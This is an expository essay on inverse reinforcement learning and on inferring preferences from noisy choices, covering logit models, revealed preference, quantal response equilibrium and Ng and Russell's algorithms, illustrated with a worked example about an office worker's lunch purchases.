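# Learning a Decision-Maker's Utility Function from Inconsistent or Noisy Behaviour: Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Its Assumptions

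## Inferring what someone wants from imperfect choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a score for good and bad results, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high score. In IRL, an observer starts with a record of someone's choices and a model of the situation in which she made them, then looks for the utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, that produced those choices. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first IRL algorithms in 2000, but economists had been working on a closely related problem for decades. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields reached very similar mathematics from separate starting points.

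People choose imperfectly because they forget things, get tired, give in to temptation and act on wrong information. An observer who assumes that every choice shows what a person wants will infer wants the person doesn't have. But if the observer can call any choice a mistake, any utility function can fit the person's behaviour. Every method in this field therefore assumes something about how people make mistakes, and the utility function it infers depends on that assumption.

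### Why not just copy the behaviour?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when the aim is to imitate a demonstrator, the inferred preferences need not be the real ones, as long as they help with the imitation. Their accuracy matters when someone wants to use them for more than imitation.

One such use is predicting behaviour in conditions nobody has seen yet. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past data give almost no direct guide to what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how a team of economists estimated what Danish car owners want from their behaviour under the existing tax, then simulated how people with those wants would behave under other taxes. The simulations favoured a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax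 on petrol, which would make most citizens better off, raise revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The team also needed a utility function to tell whether citizens would be better off, because a summary of who buys which car doesn't show that. On a much larger scale, engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, weighing traffic and distance against things like hills and scenery. The routes it recommended improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

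Another use of inferred preferences is to make better decisions than the person does. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a human expert only lets a machine act exactly like the expert, mistakes included. To improve on the expert, the machine needs a model of the expert's mistakes, so that it can determine which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. For this reason, Christiano writes, "The error model isn't an afterthought." Predictive accuracy, the usual test of a model, doesn't help to find the error model, because predicting a mistake correctly counts as much as predicting a considered choice correctly.

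In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) describe a hypothetical "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and restocks the kitchen accordingly. The owner can't resist Doritos, so he had compromised by keeping a few small bags in the house. Because he eats whatever is there, the pantry replaces the small bags with large ones, and then adds more. It predicts his eating very accurately, but he ends up eating far more Doritos than he wants to.

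### States, actions and rewards

IRL usually describes a situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. A simple example is someone at a bus stop after work who wants to get home.

A *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next. The two states here are being at the stop and being at home. An *action* is something she can do in a state, and at the stop she can either wait five minutes or walk. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after each action. Suppose that if she waits, the bus comes with probability ½ and takes her home, and otherwise she is still at the stop. If she walks, she is certain to get home. The *reward function*, R, assigns a number to each state and action for how good it is for her at that moment, say −1 for a five-minute wait, −4 for the walk and 0 for being at home. The *discount factor*,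 γ, is the weight on reward one step later. With γ = 0.9, a reward of −4 one step from now counts as −3.6 now.

A *policy*, π, is a rule giving the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. "Always walk" is a policy, and so is "wait with probability 0.8, otherwise walk". Finally, the *Q-value* Q(s,a) is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, from taking action a in state s and then following a stated policy. Let that policy be "always walk". Then Q(stop, walk) = −4, while

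Q(stop, wait) = −1 + 0.9 × (½ × 0 + ½ × (−4)) = −2.8.

So waiting once for the bus is better than setting off immediately. Her optimal policy is to wait until it comes, which is better still, at about −1.8.

Now suppose an observer knows all of this except the penalty for walking, and sees her wait. If she never makes mistakes, the penalty must be at least about 1.8, but it could be 2 or 200. Skalse and Abate describe the general problem in the same form. An agent computes a policy from a reward function R, given the transition probabilities, the starting conditions and γ. The observer sees the policy but not R, and tries to find a reward function as close as possible to R. Usually many candidates fit the same policy.

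Some of that ambiguity is harmless. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must get ¾. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must get 4. The second set of numbers is four times the first plus one, so both represent the same preferences in different units, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Choices therefore fix a utility function only up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. Cardiff has no absolute utility, and the numbers don't show whether one traveller wants Cardiff more than another does.

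Rewards in an MDP have the same freedom, but any constant must be added at every step, including the steps at home. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step, forever, adds c/(1 − γ) to the total for every policy, so their order stays the same. Adding a bonus of 2 only at the bus stop would make waiting rewarding and give her a reason never to leave.

### The behavioural model

To infer what someone wants from their choices, an observer needs a theory of how wants lead to choices. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues compare the observer to a submarine commander with no windows, who knows only when sonar pings return. The commander can convert those times into distances only because physicists know how fast sound travels in water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. Records of human behaviour are more misleading than pings, in their view, because they look as if anyone could read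 them directly.

IRL relies on a *behavioural model*, an assumed mapping from a reward function to observed behaviour, including its errors. The simplest model, which Ng and Russell started with, has the person always take an action with the highest Q-value. A common alternative is the logit rule, under which better actions are more likely but none is certain. Neither is a realistic description of how people choose. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Any model simple enough to use will therefore be wrong somewhere. This mismatch between the assumed model and the way the agent actually chooses is called *misspecification*, and a large part of the subject is working out how much of it an inference can tolerate.

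The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "revealed preference" view, held by some economists, on which preferences merely represent a person's choices or dispositions to choose. On this view, the man with the Doritos can't have chosen something he didn't want, because whatever he chose is by definition what he wanted. The view still has defenders, at least for empirical economics. But most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better than another, and this judgement helps to explain the choice. A choice can fail to match a preference only on this second view, so anyone who tries to learn preferences from *imperfect* choices has already adopted it.

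### Four ways for choices and wants to come apart

Random error is the mildest kind of imperfection. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) treats the value a person reports for something as a stable underlying value plus noise, and her choices as a second noisy measure of the same preference. The two measures must agree in their probabilities if the noise is identical in both, but they can diverge considerably if it differs, even when what she wants hasn't changed. The model explicitly assumes that the underlying preference is stable. If it is, and if she is more likely to choose better options than worse ones, then over enough choices the option she prefers will be the one she picks most often.

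More observations do not correct *systematic error*, or bias, which pushes choices in the same direction each time. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who assumes that this person's errors are random will grow increasingly confident that they value smoking. The same issue arises when companies train language models on human judgements by asking people which of two answers is better and fitting a reward function to the replies. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that neural networks often tolerate a lot of random labelling error, whereas systematic error shifts what they learn in a direction that standard training does not correct. Yet according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the usual practice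 is to set one fixed noise level for all judgements, which amounts to assuming that people's departures from their preferences are uniformly random.

*False belief* is a different problem, because the person may be reasoning well. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, describe someone who walks to a cafe that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes she knew the closing time has to attribute the trip to some other goal, and may infer that she likes walking. They also consider a person who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. He may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about what he values.

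Choices can also vary without any error because of *changing preference*. What someone wants can depend on the season or on what they had yesterday. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, adds that the utilities behind a decision can depend on how many options are offered and in what order, and that they can differ between a hypothetical choice in a survey and a real one in a shop. But a change in behaviour is weak evidence of a change in preference. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still finding out which actions serve them best, so their choices change from week to week while their preferences stay the same.

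### Ten lunches

We can compare the methods using a running example. Hanna intends to eat well, and says so. Her office canteen sells salads and doughnuts, and over ten working days she buys a salad seven times and a doughnut three times. In MDP terms, the state is Hanna at the counter, the actions are the two purchases, and the reward covers both the pleasure of eating and how she feels afterwards. The observer knows the totals from her receipts and wants to help her. At least four interpretations of her choices are consistent with those totals.

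The least interesting explanation is that Hanna mildly prefers salad and chooses a bit carelessly. On three days she took a doughnut more or less by mistake, which mattered little because she likes doughnuts almost as much. If this explanation is right, it makes sense to order salad for her every day, though she would be only slightly happier with it.

She may instead want the salad much more than seven choices out of ten suggest, but give in to the doughnuts when they are warm and next to the till. In that case she needs help before lunch, such as ordering in the morning or having the canteen move the tray. This reading also requires the observer to decide which of her preferences count, which can't be determined from her receipts. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model such a person as two selves, one impulsive and one forward-looking,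 and count the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's actual ones. Most people who have regretted an impulsive choice would probably agree, but this is a judgement that the modeller brings to the data. An observer who sided with the impulsive self would infer a different utility function from the same three doughnut purchases.

A third possibility is that the salad had sold out on those days, or that Hanna thought it had because nobody had updated the menu board. She may prefer salad every time. If so, she has no problem with self-control, and someone should update the board instead of moving the tray.

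Finally, Hanna may like variety. Salad is her favourite lunch, but she likes it less on the fourth day running, and an occasional doughnut is what she wants and fits her idea of eating well. In that case she needs no advice, and an assistant that ordered salad for her ten times out of ten would make her worse off. To represent this explanation, the observer has to include what Hanna ate on previous days in the state. If the state contains only the counter and the two options, her taste for variety will look like noise.

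These readings are plausible. When Evans and colleagues showed people a simple map of someone who set off towards a vegetarian cafe but ended up in a doughnut shop, the explanations included temptation, a wish for variety, a preference for doughnuts and ignorance of which shops were open.

More receipts of the same kind would not show which of the four readings is right. If the observer recorded a thousand lunches and found three hundred doughnuts, she could predict Hanna's doughnut rate very accurately, but all four readings would fit as well as they did before. Other information might separate them, such as whether the doughnut days were the days when the tray stood by the till, whether the board was wrong on those days, or whether Hanna ever chose a doughnut at two lunches in a row. Even then, the tray or the board can count as evidence about what Hanna wants only if the observer has already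 thought of temptation, false belief or variety and built it into the behavioural model.

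## Models of noisy choice in psychology and economics, 1927 to 2008

Economists first looked for utility functions that would fit a person's purchases exactly. Under Paul Samuelson's 1938 idea of revealed preference, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another must like the one she bought at least as much. If the other basket was cheaper and she always prefers more to less, she must like hers strictly more. Her purchases contradict each other if they form a cycle in which A is at least as good as B, B at least as good as C, and so on back to A, with at least one strict preference.

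Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, survey the theorem that Sydney Afriat proved about such cycles in 1967. If the purchases contain none, some continuous and increasing utility function explains every one of them. A computer can check this by looking for a utility level u and a positive value of money m for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

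u_s ≤ u_t + m_t × (cost of basket s − cost of basket t, both at the prices of t).

The proviso about preferring more to less is needed because a shopper who was indifferent between everything could buy anything without being inconsistent.

Real purchases often contain cycles. Economists usually measure how bad the cycles are with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, which is 1 for a shopper with no cycles. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, works through an example in which a shopper spends 1 on each of two trips. On the first trip she buys basket A, though B would have cost 0.5. On the second she buys B, though A would have cost 0.8. To compute the index, we shrink the budget in every comparison by the same proportion until no cycle remains. At just under 80 per cent of her budget, A no longer counts as affordable on the second trip, so the cycle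 disappears and the index is 0.8.

*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) interprets this shopper's score to mean that some utility function exists under which she never spent more than 20 per cent too much to reach the utility she got. Many papers instead interpret such a score as the share of money wasted, here 20 per cent. Echenique objects that she could have bought the same two baskets for 1.3 instead of 2 by buying each on the other day, which would make the waste 35 per cent. The index also doesn't measure how often someone makes mistakes. In Echenique's example, Alice follows one set of tastes in nine periods out of ten and Bob switches between two sets every period, yet both score 0.8. Murphy and Banerjee add that the index can equal 1 even when choices violate the axioms, and that such cases made up most of the violations in three of the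 four studies they reviewed.

Exact tests reveal very little about Hanna's preferences from her ten lunches. Suppose the salad and the doughnut cost the same. Her seven salad purchases then show that she likes salad at least as much as doughnuts, and her three doughnut purchases show the reverse, so the only utility function that fits is one in which she is indifferent. That function would fit equally well if she had bought nine salads and one doughnut. To learn from the proportions, an observer needs a theory in which they depend on how much she prefers one lunch to the other.

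### Random utility

Psychologists already had a theory of inconsistent choice from laboratory work on perception. People who judge which of two lights is brighter, or which of two sounds is louder, are nearly always right when the difference is large and often wrong when it is small. In 1927 Louis Thurstone proposed that the same stimulus produces a slightly different sensation each time, scattered in a bell curve around a typical value, and that a person picks whichever stimulus produces the stronger sensation on that occasion. Researchers can therefore use how often a person picks one stimulus over another to work out how far apart the two typical values are, in units of the scatter.

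Duncan Luce started in 1959 from the axiom that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing x and y stays the same whatever else is on offer, a property called independence from irrelevant alternatives. It follows that every option has a positive weight, and that its probability is its weight divided by the sum of the weights of all the options on offer. With two options, this is the model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, explain why the weights can't be the payoffs themselves. Payoffs can be negative, and adding a constant to all of them would change the probabilities. Options worth 1 and 2 would have odds of one to two, but adding 100 to both would make the odds almost even. Setting the weight to exp(β × payoff) solves both problems and gives the logit rule.

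Daniel McFadden connected Luce's rule to Thurstone's picture in the 1970s, and applied it to things like commuters' choice of route. In his version, option i has utility U_i = v_i + ε_i, where v_i is the part that the observer models and ε_i is a random shock, independent across options and occasions. The person picks the option with the highest U. Suppose the shocks follow an extreme-value distribution, so that

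Pr(ε_i ≤ z) = exp(−e^(−βz)).

The shock distribution looks like a bell curve with a longer right tail, and a larger β means smaller shocks. If w_i = exp(βv_i), then Pr(U_i ≤ u) = exp(−w_i e^(−βu)). W denotes the sum of all the w's.

For option i to win with utility u, all the others must fall below u. The shocks are independent, so we can multiply the separate probabilities, which gives exp(−(W − w_i) e^(−βu)). Multiplying this by the density of U_i at u, which is βw_i e^(−βu) exp(−w_i e^(−βu)), and integrating over u gives the probability that i wins. With the substitution t = e^(−βu), the integral becomes simple:

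Pr(i) = ∫₀^∞ w_i e^(−Wt) dt = w_i / W = exp(βv_i) / Σ_j exp(βv_j).

This is the logit rule. No other distribution of independent shocks produces it in general. Matějka and McKay remark in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that there is no clear economic or psychological reason for the shocks to have this distribution. It is convenient because it gives the integral a closed-form solution. In 1987 John Rust extended the model to choices over time, with Q-values in place of the v's.

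Now the ten lunches are informative. The logit rule makes the odds of salad over doughnut equal to exp(β × gap), where the gap is the utility of salad minus that of the doughnut. The observed odds are 7 to 3, so

β × gap = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85.

If the observer assumes β = 1, the gap is 0.85. If she assumes β = 2, meaning that Hanna chooses more consistently, the gap is 0.42, and with β = ½ it is 1.69. With only ten lunches, the standard error on the 0.85 is about 0.69, so even a mild preference for doughnuts is within the margin of error. A thousand lunches in the same proportion would reduce the standard error to 0.07, but they would still determine only the product of β and the gap, so doubling the assumed β would still halve the inferred gap.

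An observer can avoid this problem if she only needs to measure the gap in money. Suppose the canteen adds one euro to the price of salad, and the share of Hanna's lunches that are salad falls to half. The extra euro exactly offsets her preference for salad, so salad is worth one euro more to her than a doughnut, whatever β is. This assumes that the shocks stayed the same when the price changed.

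### Noisy players in games

In a game, how good an action is depends on what the other players do, and they make errors too. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined a *quantal response equilibrium* for such players. In this equilibrium, each player chooses by the logit rule, or another rule under which people choose better options more often. The rule is applied to the expected payoff of each action, given the probabilities with which the other players choose theirs. As β goes to infinity, the logit version approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

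One of the experiments McKelvey and Palfrey fitted was Jack Ochs's asymmetric game of matching pennies. Each player has two actions. The row player wins if the actions match, earning 4 units if both play their first action and 1 if both play their second. The column player earns 1 unit if the actions don't match. In the Nash equilibrium, the row player plays the first action half the time, because the column player could exploit any other mixture, and the column player plays the first action one time in five. Most people would expect the row player to choose the first action more than half the time, and quantal response equilibrium predicts this. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, repeated their estimation and got the same values of β (which game theorists usually write as λ), with payoffs in 1982 US cents.

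| Rounds | Row plays first action: observed | fitted | Column plays first action: observed | fitted | β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 1.85 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 61.0% | 39.3% | 40.5% | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 61.4% | 30.2% | 30.1% | 3.31 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 50.0% | 28.5% | 20.0% | effectively infinite |

The fit for rounds 33 to 48 is very good, but the last four rounds are odd. Turocy also tried a quicker method, which takes the opponents' observed play as given and fits the logit rule to the resulting expected payoffs. On those four rounds it gives β = 0, which is pure guessing, while the original method gives perfect maximisation, or infinite β. The quicker method gives zero because both players more often chose the action that paid less against their opponent's actual play, and no positive β can produce that. Four rounds are too few to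 make much of, but an estimate that can jump from infinity to zero on the same data, depending on the method, is not a reliable basis for inferring anything else.

The experimenters also had an advantage over IRL, because they set the payoffs themselves and only had to estimate β. But they still had to assume that players cared only about their own earnings. Goeree and colleagues discuss a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 8 each and two defectors earn 3.5 each, while a lone defector earns 10 and the other player earns nothing. Defecting always pays more, yet 20 to 25 per cent of players cooperated with strangers in the later rounds. The logit equilibrium with β = 0.4 predicts about 22 per cent cooperation and treats all of it as error. Some of those players may have cooperated because they wanted the other person to do well, in which case the model treats a preference as noise.

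### What the logit rule assumes

IRL adopted the logit rule under the name Boltzmann rationality, using Q-values as the utilities. It therefore inherited the rule's assumptions, and economists had already found problems with most of them.

Gérard Debreu criticised independence from irrelevant alternatives in his 1960 review of Luce's book. His example used recordings of Debussy and Beethoven, but the usual version, which Blavatskyy (2023) sets out, is about buses. A commuter takes the car half the time and a blue bus half the time. The bus company then adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. She should still take the car half the time and each bus a quarter of the time. But Luce's axiom requires the odds of car against blue bus to stay at one to one, so the logit rule predicts that she will take each of the three a third of the time.

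The logit rule causes an equally serious error when an observer uses it to infer preferences from choices. If the commuter takes the car half the time and each bus a quarter of the time, the observer will infer that she prefers the car to either bus by ln 2/β. Before the red bus arrived, the same observer would have inferred that she was indifferent. In Hanna's canteen, if the cook divides the doughnuts into plain and sugared ones that Hanna likes equally, the rule predicts that her share of salads will fall from 70 per cent to 7 in 13, or 54 per cent. Two-option data can't reveal the problem, because the independence axiom only has consequences when the menu changes. These errors arise because Boltzmann rationality satisfies the axiom, although Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that it violates it.

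The bus example relies on the assumption that errors are independent across options. But anything that makes the commuter want to take a bus this morning applies to both buses, so their shocks should move together. Some economic models, such as nested logit, allow for this by letting similar options share part of their shock. Independence across days is doubtful too. If a bad night's sleep makes doughnuts more attractive for the rest of the week, Hanna's ten lunches contain much less information than ten independent choices would.

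When a model with independent and identically distributed errors fails to fit, the problem may be its utility function rather than its assumptions about errors. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, mention that Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected such a model in a study of matching pennies, then got it to fit by adding risk aversion, which changes the utility function but not the errors. Someone trying to learn the utility function would want to know whether that change was right or whether the error assumptions should have changed instead.

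Under the logit rule, the probability of an error also depends only on differences in utility. If utility is money, a person is as likely to choose wrongly between prices of 10 and 11 euros as between 10,000 and 10,001. Haile and colleagues note that one might expect larger payoffs to come with larger errors. An experimenter can test this by raising both payoffs while keeping the gap between them fixed. Outside the laboratory, a researcher would first need to know the utilities.

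Another assumption is that β is the same for every task. This makes strong predictions about high stakes. If Hanna's β stayed fixed while her gap grew tenfold, her share of salads would rise from 70 per cent to more than 99.9. The evidence is mostly against the assumption. In Ochs's experiment the best-fitting β changed as the players gained experience, though the payoffs stayed the same. Among the other cases Haile and colleagues list, a formal test rejected a fixed error distribution across treatments, and Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly from one game to another. However, one set of errors accounted for behaviour across several versions of the traveller's dilemma, and Goeree and colleagues found that β = 0.4, the value from the prisoner's dilemma, also roughly fitted a coordination game. Players in that game conceded 37 per cent of the time, compared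 with about 40 per cent predicted by the model and 25 per cent in the symmetric Nash equilibrium. But Goeree and colleagues warn that there is no general reason to expect a β to carry over between experiments.

People don't seem to have a general level of consistency either. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) used revealed-preference scores such as Afriat's index to compare people's risky choices in an experiment with their food purchases in a supermarket, and found no correlation between the two sets of scores. These scores are not estimates of β, but the result suggests that an observer can't measure how consistently someone chooses in one setting and apply that measurement to another.

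The most consequential assumption for learning preferences is that there is no systematic bias. Under the logit rule, the better option is always the more likely one. Suppose that the smell of warm doughnuts makes Hanna choose every day as if they were better for her by a constant b than they are. The odds then give β × (gap − b) = 0.85. With β = 1 and b = 1, salad is better by 1.85, but an observer who assumes no bias estimates 0.85, less than half the true gap. With b = 2, the same receipts imply a gap of 2.85. In a laboratory game with known payoffs, we can check for bias by seeing whether people choose the better-paying action more often. The observer in the canteen can't make this check without already knowing which lunch is better for Hanna, which is what the observer is trying to learn.

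### Whether errors can explain everything

Relaxing these assumptions makes the model more realistic, but also easier to fit to any behaviour. Haile and colleagues (2008) proved that in any game, any behaviour that gives every action some chance is a quantal response equilibrium under some distribution of errors. This remains true if the errors must average zero and be either independent across actions or identically distributed across them. The model rules out some behaviour only if the errors must be both independent and identically distributed.

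Goeree and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an example that can be adapted to Hanna. Suppose she really prefers the doughnut, which is worth 1 to her, to the salad, which is worth 0. The doughnut has no shock, while the salad has a shock of +2 on 70 per cent of days and about −4.67 on the other 30 per cent. She then buys salad 70 per cent of the time, although it is the worse lunch and her errors average zero. Haile and colleagues conclude that if known payoffs don't restrict behaviour, then behaviour in a single game can't reveal anything about unknown payoffs. The same holds for one person choosing from one menu.

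Goeree and colleagues reply that the objection does not matter in practice, because nearly everyone who uses these models assumes independent and identical errors. With two actions, that assumption alone means a person chooses the better one more than half the time. So cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma must stay below 50 per cent, and the rate of conceding in the coordination game must lie between 25 and 50 per cent. Data could contradict these predictions, but how much behaviour the models rule out varies. Haile and colleagues point to a three-action game in McKelvey and Palfrey's paper where, once players have stopped using an obviously bad action, logit equilibrium allows almost any split between the other two, as long as the Nash action is at least as common as the other.

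Haile and colleagues recommend comparing behaviour across games or menus, which gives stronger tests. If errors keep the same distribution when payoffs change, people must choose an action more often when it alone becomes more attractive. If errors keep the same distribution when options are removed from a menu, no remaining option can become less likely to be chosen. Neither test requires extreme-value errors, or even independent ones. This seems a good enough answer for someone testing a theory of games with known payoffs, but someone trying to learn Hanna's preferences is worse off, because the conclusion that she prefers salad depends on the assumption about errors as much as on the seven salads.

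### Mistakes, hidden tastes or costly information

So far "error" has loosely meant whatever makes choices vary. Psychologists usually meant mistakes of perception or calculation. Economists more often interpreted the shocks as tastes that the observer can't see. In the dynamic models that Rawat and Rust survey, people always take the best action given everything they know, so Hanna's three doughnuts would all be correct decisions. Choices look random in these models only because the observer can't see part of the reward.

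Matějka and McKay derive the same formula from the cost of finding things out. Suppose Hanna doesn't know how good today's salad and doughnut are, but can investigate at a price κ per unit of information. The unit comes from information theory, and the total cost is proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions she would need to ask on average. She decides what to ask and how much. Write P_i(v) for her probability of choosing option i when the true payoffs are v, and P_i⁰ for its average over all the situations she thinks possible. She maximises her expected payoff minus the cost of information. At the best strategy,

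v_i − κ ln(P_i(v)/P_i⁰)

must have the same value for every option she might choose, since otherwise she could gain by shifting some probability from one to another. Rearranging gives

P_i(v) = P_i⁰ exp(v_i/κ) / Σ_j P_j⁰ exp(v_j/κ).

If the options look alike before she investigates, all the P⁰ are equal and cancel, which leaves the ordinary logit rule with β = 1/κ. Otherwise, her expectations also affect her choices. If Hanna expects the salad to be better and her P⁰ for it is 0.7, she will choose it 70 per cent of the time even on a day when the two lunches are equally good. An observer using the ordinary logit rule would wrongly infer that the salad's utility was higher by 0.85/β that day.

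These accounts can predict the same choices from one menu and different choices when it changes. Someone who knows that the red and blue buses are equally fast has no reason to investigate both, and Matějka and McKay show that she ignores the duplicate, as Debreu thought she should. They also show that adding an option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen, which can't happen in any random utility model. Changing the menu could therefore help to show where the noise comes from, but Hanna's canteen offers the same two lunches every day.

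The source of the noise matters to anyone who wants to help her. Suppose β = 1, the doughnut is worth 0 and the salad 0.85, and an assistant orders salad for her every day. If the doughnuts were mistakes, she averages about 0.6 per lunch when she chooses for herself, and the assistant raises this to 0.85, a gain of about a quarter of a unit.

If the shocks reflect hidden tastes, Hanna is better off choosing for herself than eating salad every day, because she takes the doughnut exactly when she wants it more. With shocks that average zero, her expected utility from choosing for herself is (1/β) ln Σ exp(βv_i), which economists call the log-sum. For Hanna, this is ln(10/3), or 1.20. The assistant lowers her expected utility to 0.85, a loss of more than a third of a unit per lunch.

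Now suppose she chooses inconsistently because she lacks information. Each day she knows that one lunch is better by 0.85, but thinks either is equally likely to be the better one, and she investigates as much as is worthwhile. She gets the same 0.59 from her lunches, but the effort of investigating reduces this by 0.08, to 0.51. An assistant that already knows which lunch is better, or a reliable menu board, would make her better off by about a third of a unit. This last calculation treats each lunch as a separate decision. Rawat and Rust note that Matějka and McKay's model covers only a single decision, whereas someone who ate at the same counter for ten days would presumably have learned something about which lunch is better.

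## Ng and Russell's algorithms and the assumption of optimal behaviour, 1998 to 2006

While economists were debating why people's choices vary, the computer scientists who wrote the first inverse reinforcement learning algorithms set the question aside and assumed that the agent always takes an optimal action. This assumption makes long sequences of actions much easier to analyse, but it rules out mistakes.

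Control engineers had made the same assumption in the 1960s. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked when a given rule for controlling a linear system is the best rule under some cost function. Suppose a helmsman moves his boat back at kx metres per second whenever it is x metres off course. His cost function adds up, over every second, q times the square of his distance off course plus the square of his sideways speed. The rule that minimises this total has k = √q, so an observer who measures k can calculate q. Engineers soon tried the same approach on people operating controls by hand. But if the helmsman is tired and corrects his course half as strongly as usual, the observer will conclude that he cares only a quarter as much about staying on course.

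Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem for machine learning. The observer measures the agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, along with its sensory inputs if needed, and may not have a model of the environment. One motivation was the study of animals. A foraging bee trades off nectar against flight time and the risk from wind and predators, and a biologist can't know in advance how much weight the bee gives to each. Russell knew of the work in economics, since the abstract cites Thomas Sargent's 1978 estimates of firms' demand for labour and a 1994 paper by John Rust on whether people behave according to Bellman's principle of optimality. The first IRL algorithms assumed that the agent they observed behaved optimally.

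### When is a policy optimal?

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began by describing every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. They let the reward depend only on the state, so R is a list with one number per state. The action the policy chooses in each state is labelled a1. For each action a, P_a is the table whose row i gives the probabilities of the next state after taking a in state i.

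Let V be the list of expected total rewards from each state onwards if the agent keeps following its policy. Each entry is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever a1 leads:

V = R + γP_a1 V, so V = (I − γP_a1)^-1 R.

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inverse exists because γ is less than 1. The current reward is the same whatever the agent does next, so a1 is at least as good as another action a if it leads to states that are at least as valuable on average. This must hold in every state:

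P_a1 V ≥ P_a V.

Substituting for V gives the theorem. Action a1 is optimal everywhere exactly when, for every other action a,

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^-1 R ≥ 0,

where the inequality applies to every row. The condition only compares the policy with deviating once and then returning to it. That is enough, because an agent that can't gain from any single deviation can't gain from a series of them either.

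The theorem turns a question about behaviour over an unlimited future into a finite list of linear inequalities. R = 0 always satisfies them, as does any reward that is equal in all states, because an agent with such a reward has no reason to prefer one action to another and every policy is optimal for it. Requiring a1 to be strictly better than the alternatives rules out zero. But as Skanda Vaidyanath explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the paper, this still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero.

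### Choosing one reward function

Ng and Russell used two rules of thumb to choose among the many solutions. They preferred rewards under which the agent's action beats the next best action by a wide margin, and they preferred small rewards, which they regarded as simpler. Their first algorithm maximises

Σ_i min_a (P_a1(i) − P_a(i))(I − γP_a1)^-1 R − λ Σ_i |R_i|,

where P_a(i) is row i of P_a and the minimum is over actions other than a1. Apart from a constant factor of γ, the first sum adds up the gaps in Q-value between the chosen action and its closest rival. The second sum is a penalty on large rewards, and λ sets its weight. The solution must satisfy the theorem's inequalities, and no reward may exceed a fixed size R_max, because otherwise doubling all the rewards would double the margin without end. This is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

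We can solve a small one by hand. Suppose Hanna buys a salad every single day. State 1 is having just eaten a doughnut and state 2 is having just eaten a salad. Buying a salad (a1) always leads to state 2, and buying a doughnut (a2) always leads to state 1. With γ = 0.9, the values under her policy are

V₂ = R₂ + 0.9V₂ = 10R₂ and V₁ = R₁ + 0.9V₂ = R₁ + 9R₂.

The theorem requires V₂ − V₁ ≥ 0 in both states, which reduces to R₂ ≥ R₁. So her perfect record shows only that she likes salad at least as much as doughnuts.

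The linear programme nevertheless gives a precise answer. Its objective is 2(R₂ − R₁) − λ(|R₁| + |R₂|), with both rewards between −1 and 1. Raising R₂ above zero by one unit adds 2 to the margin and costs λ, and so does lowering R₁ below zero. If λ is less than 2, it pays to go as far as the bounds allow, and the answer is (−1, 1). If λ is more than 2, the answer is (0, 0). Other reasonable-looking rules give other answers from the same lunches:

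| Rule for choosing | Doughnut, R₁ | Salad, R₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty on size with λ = 1, rewards from −1 to 1 | −1 | 1 |
| The same with λ = 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty on size with λ = 1, rewards from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Penalty on squared size with λ = 2, rewards from −1 to 1 | −½ | ½ |

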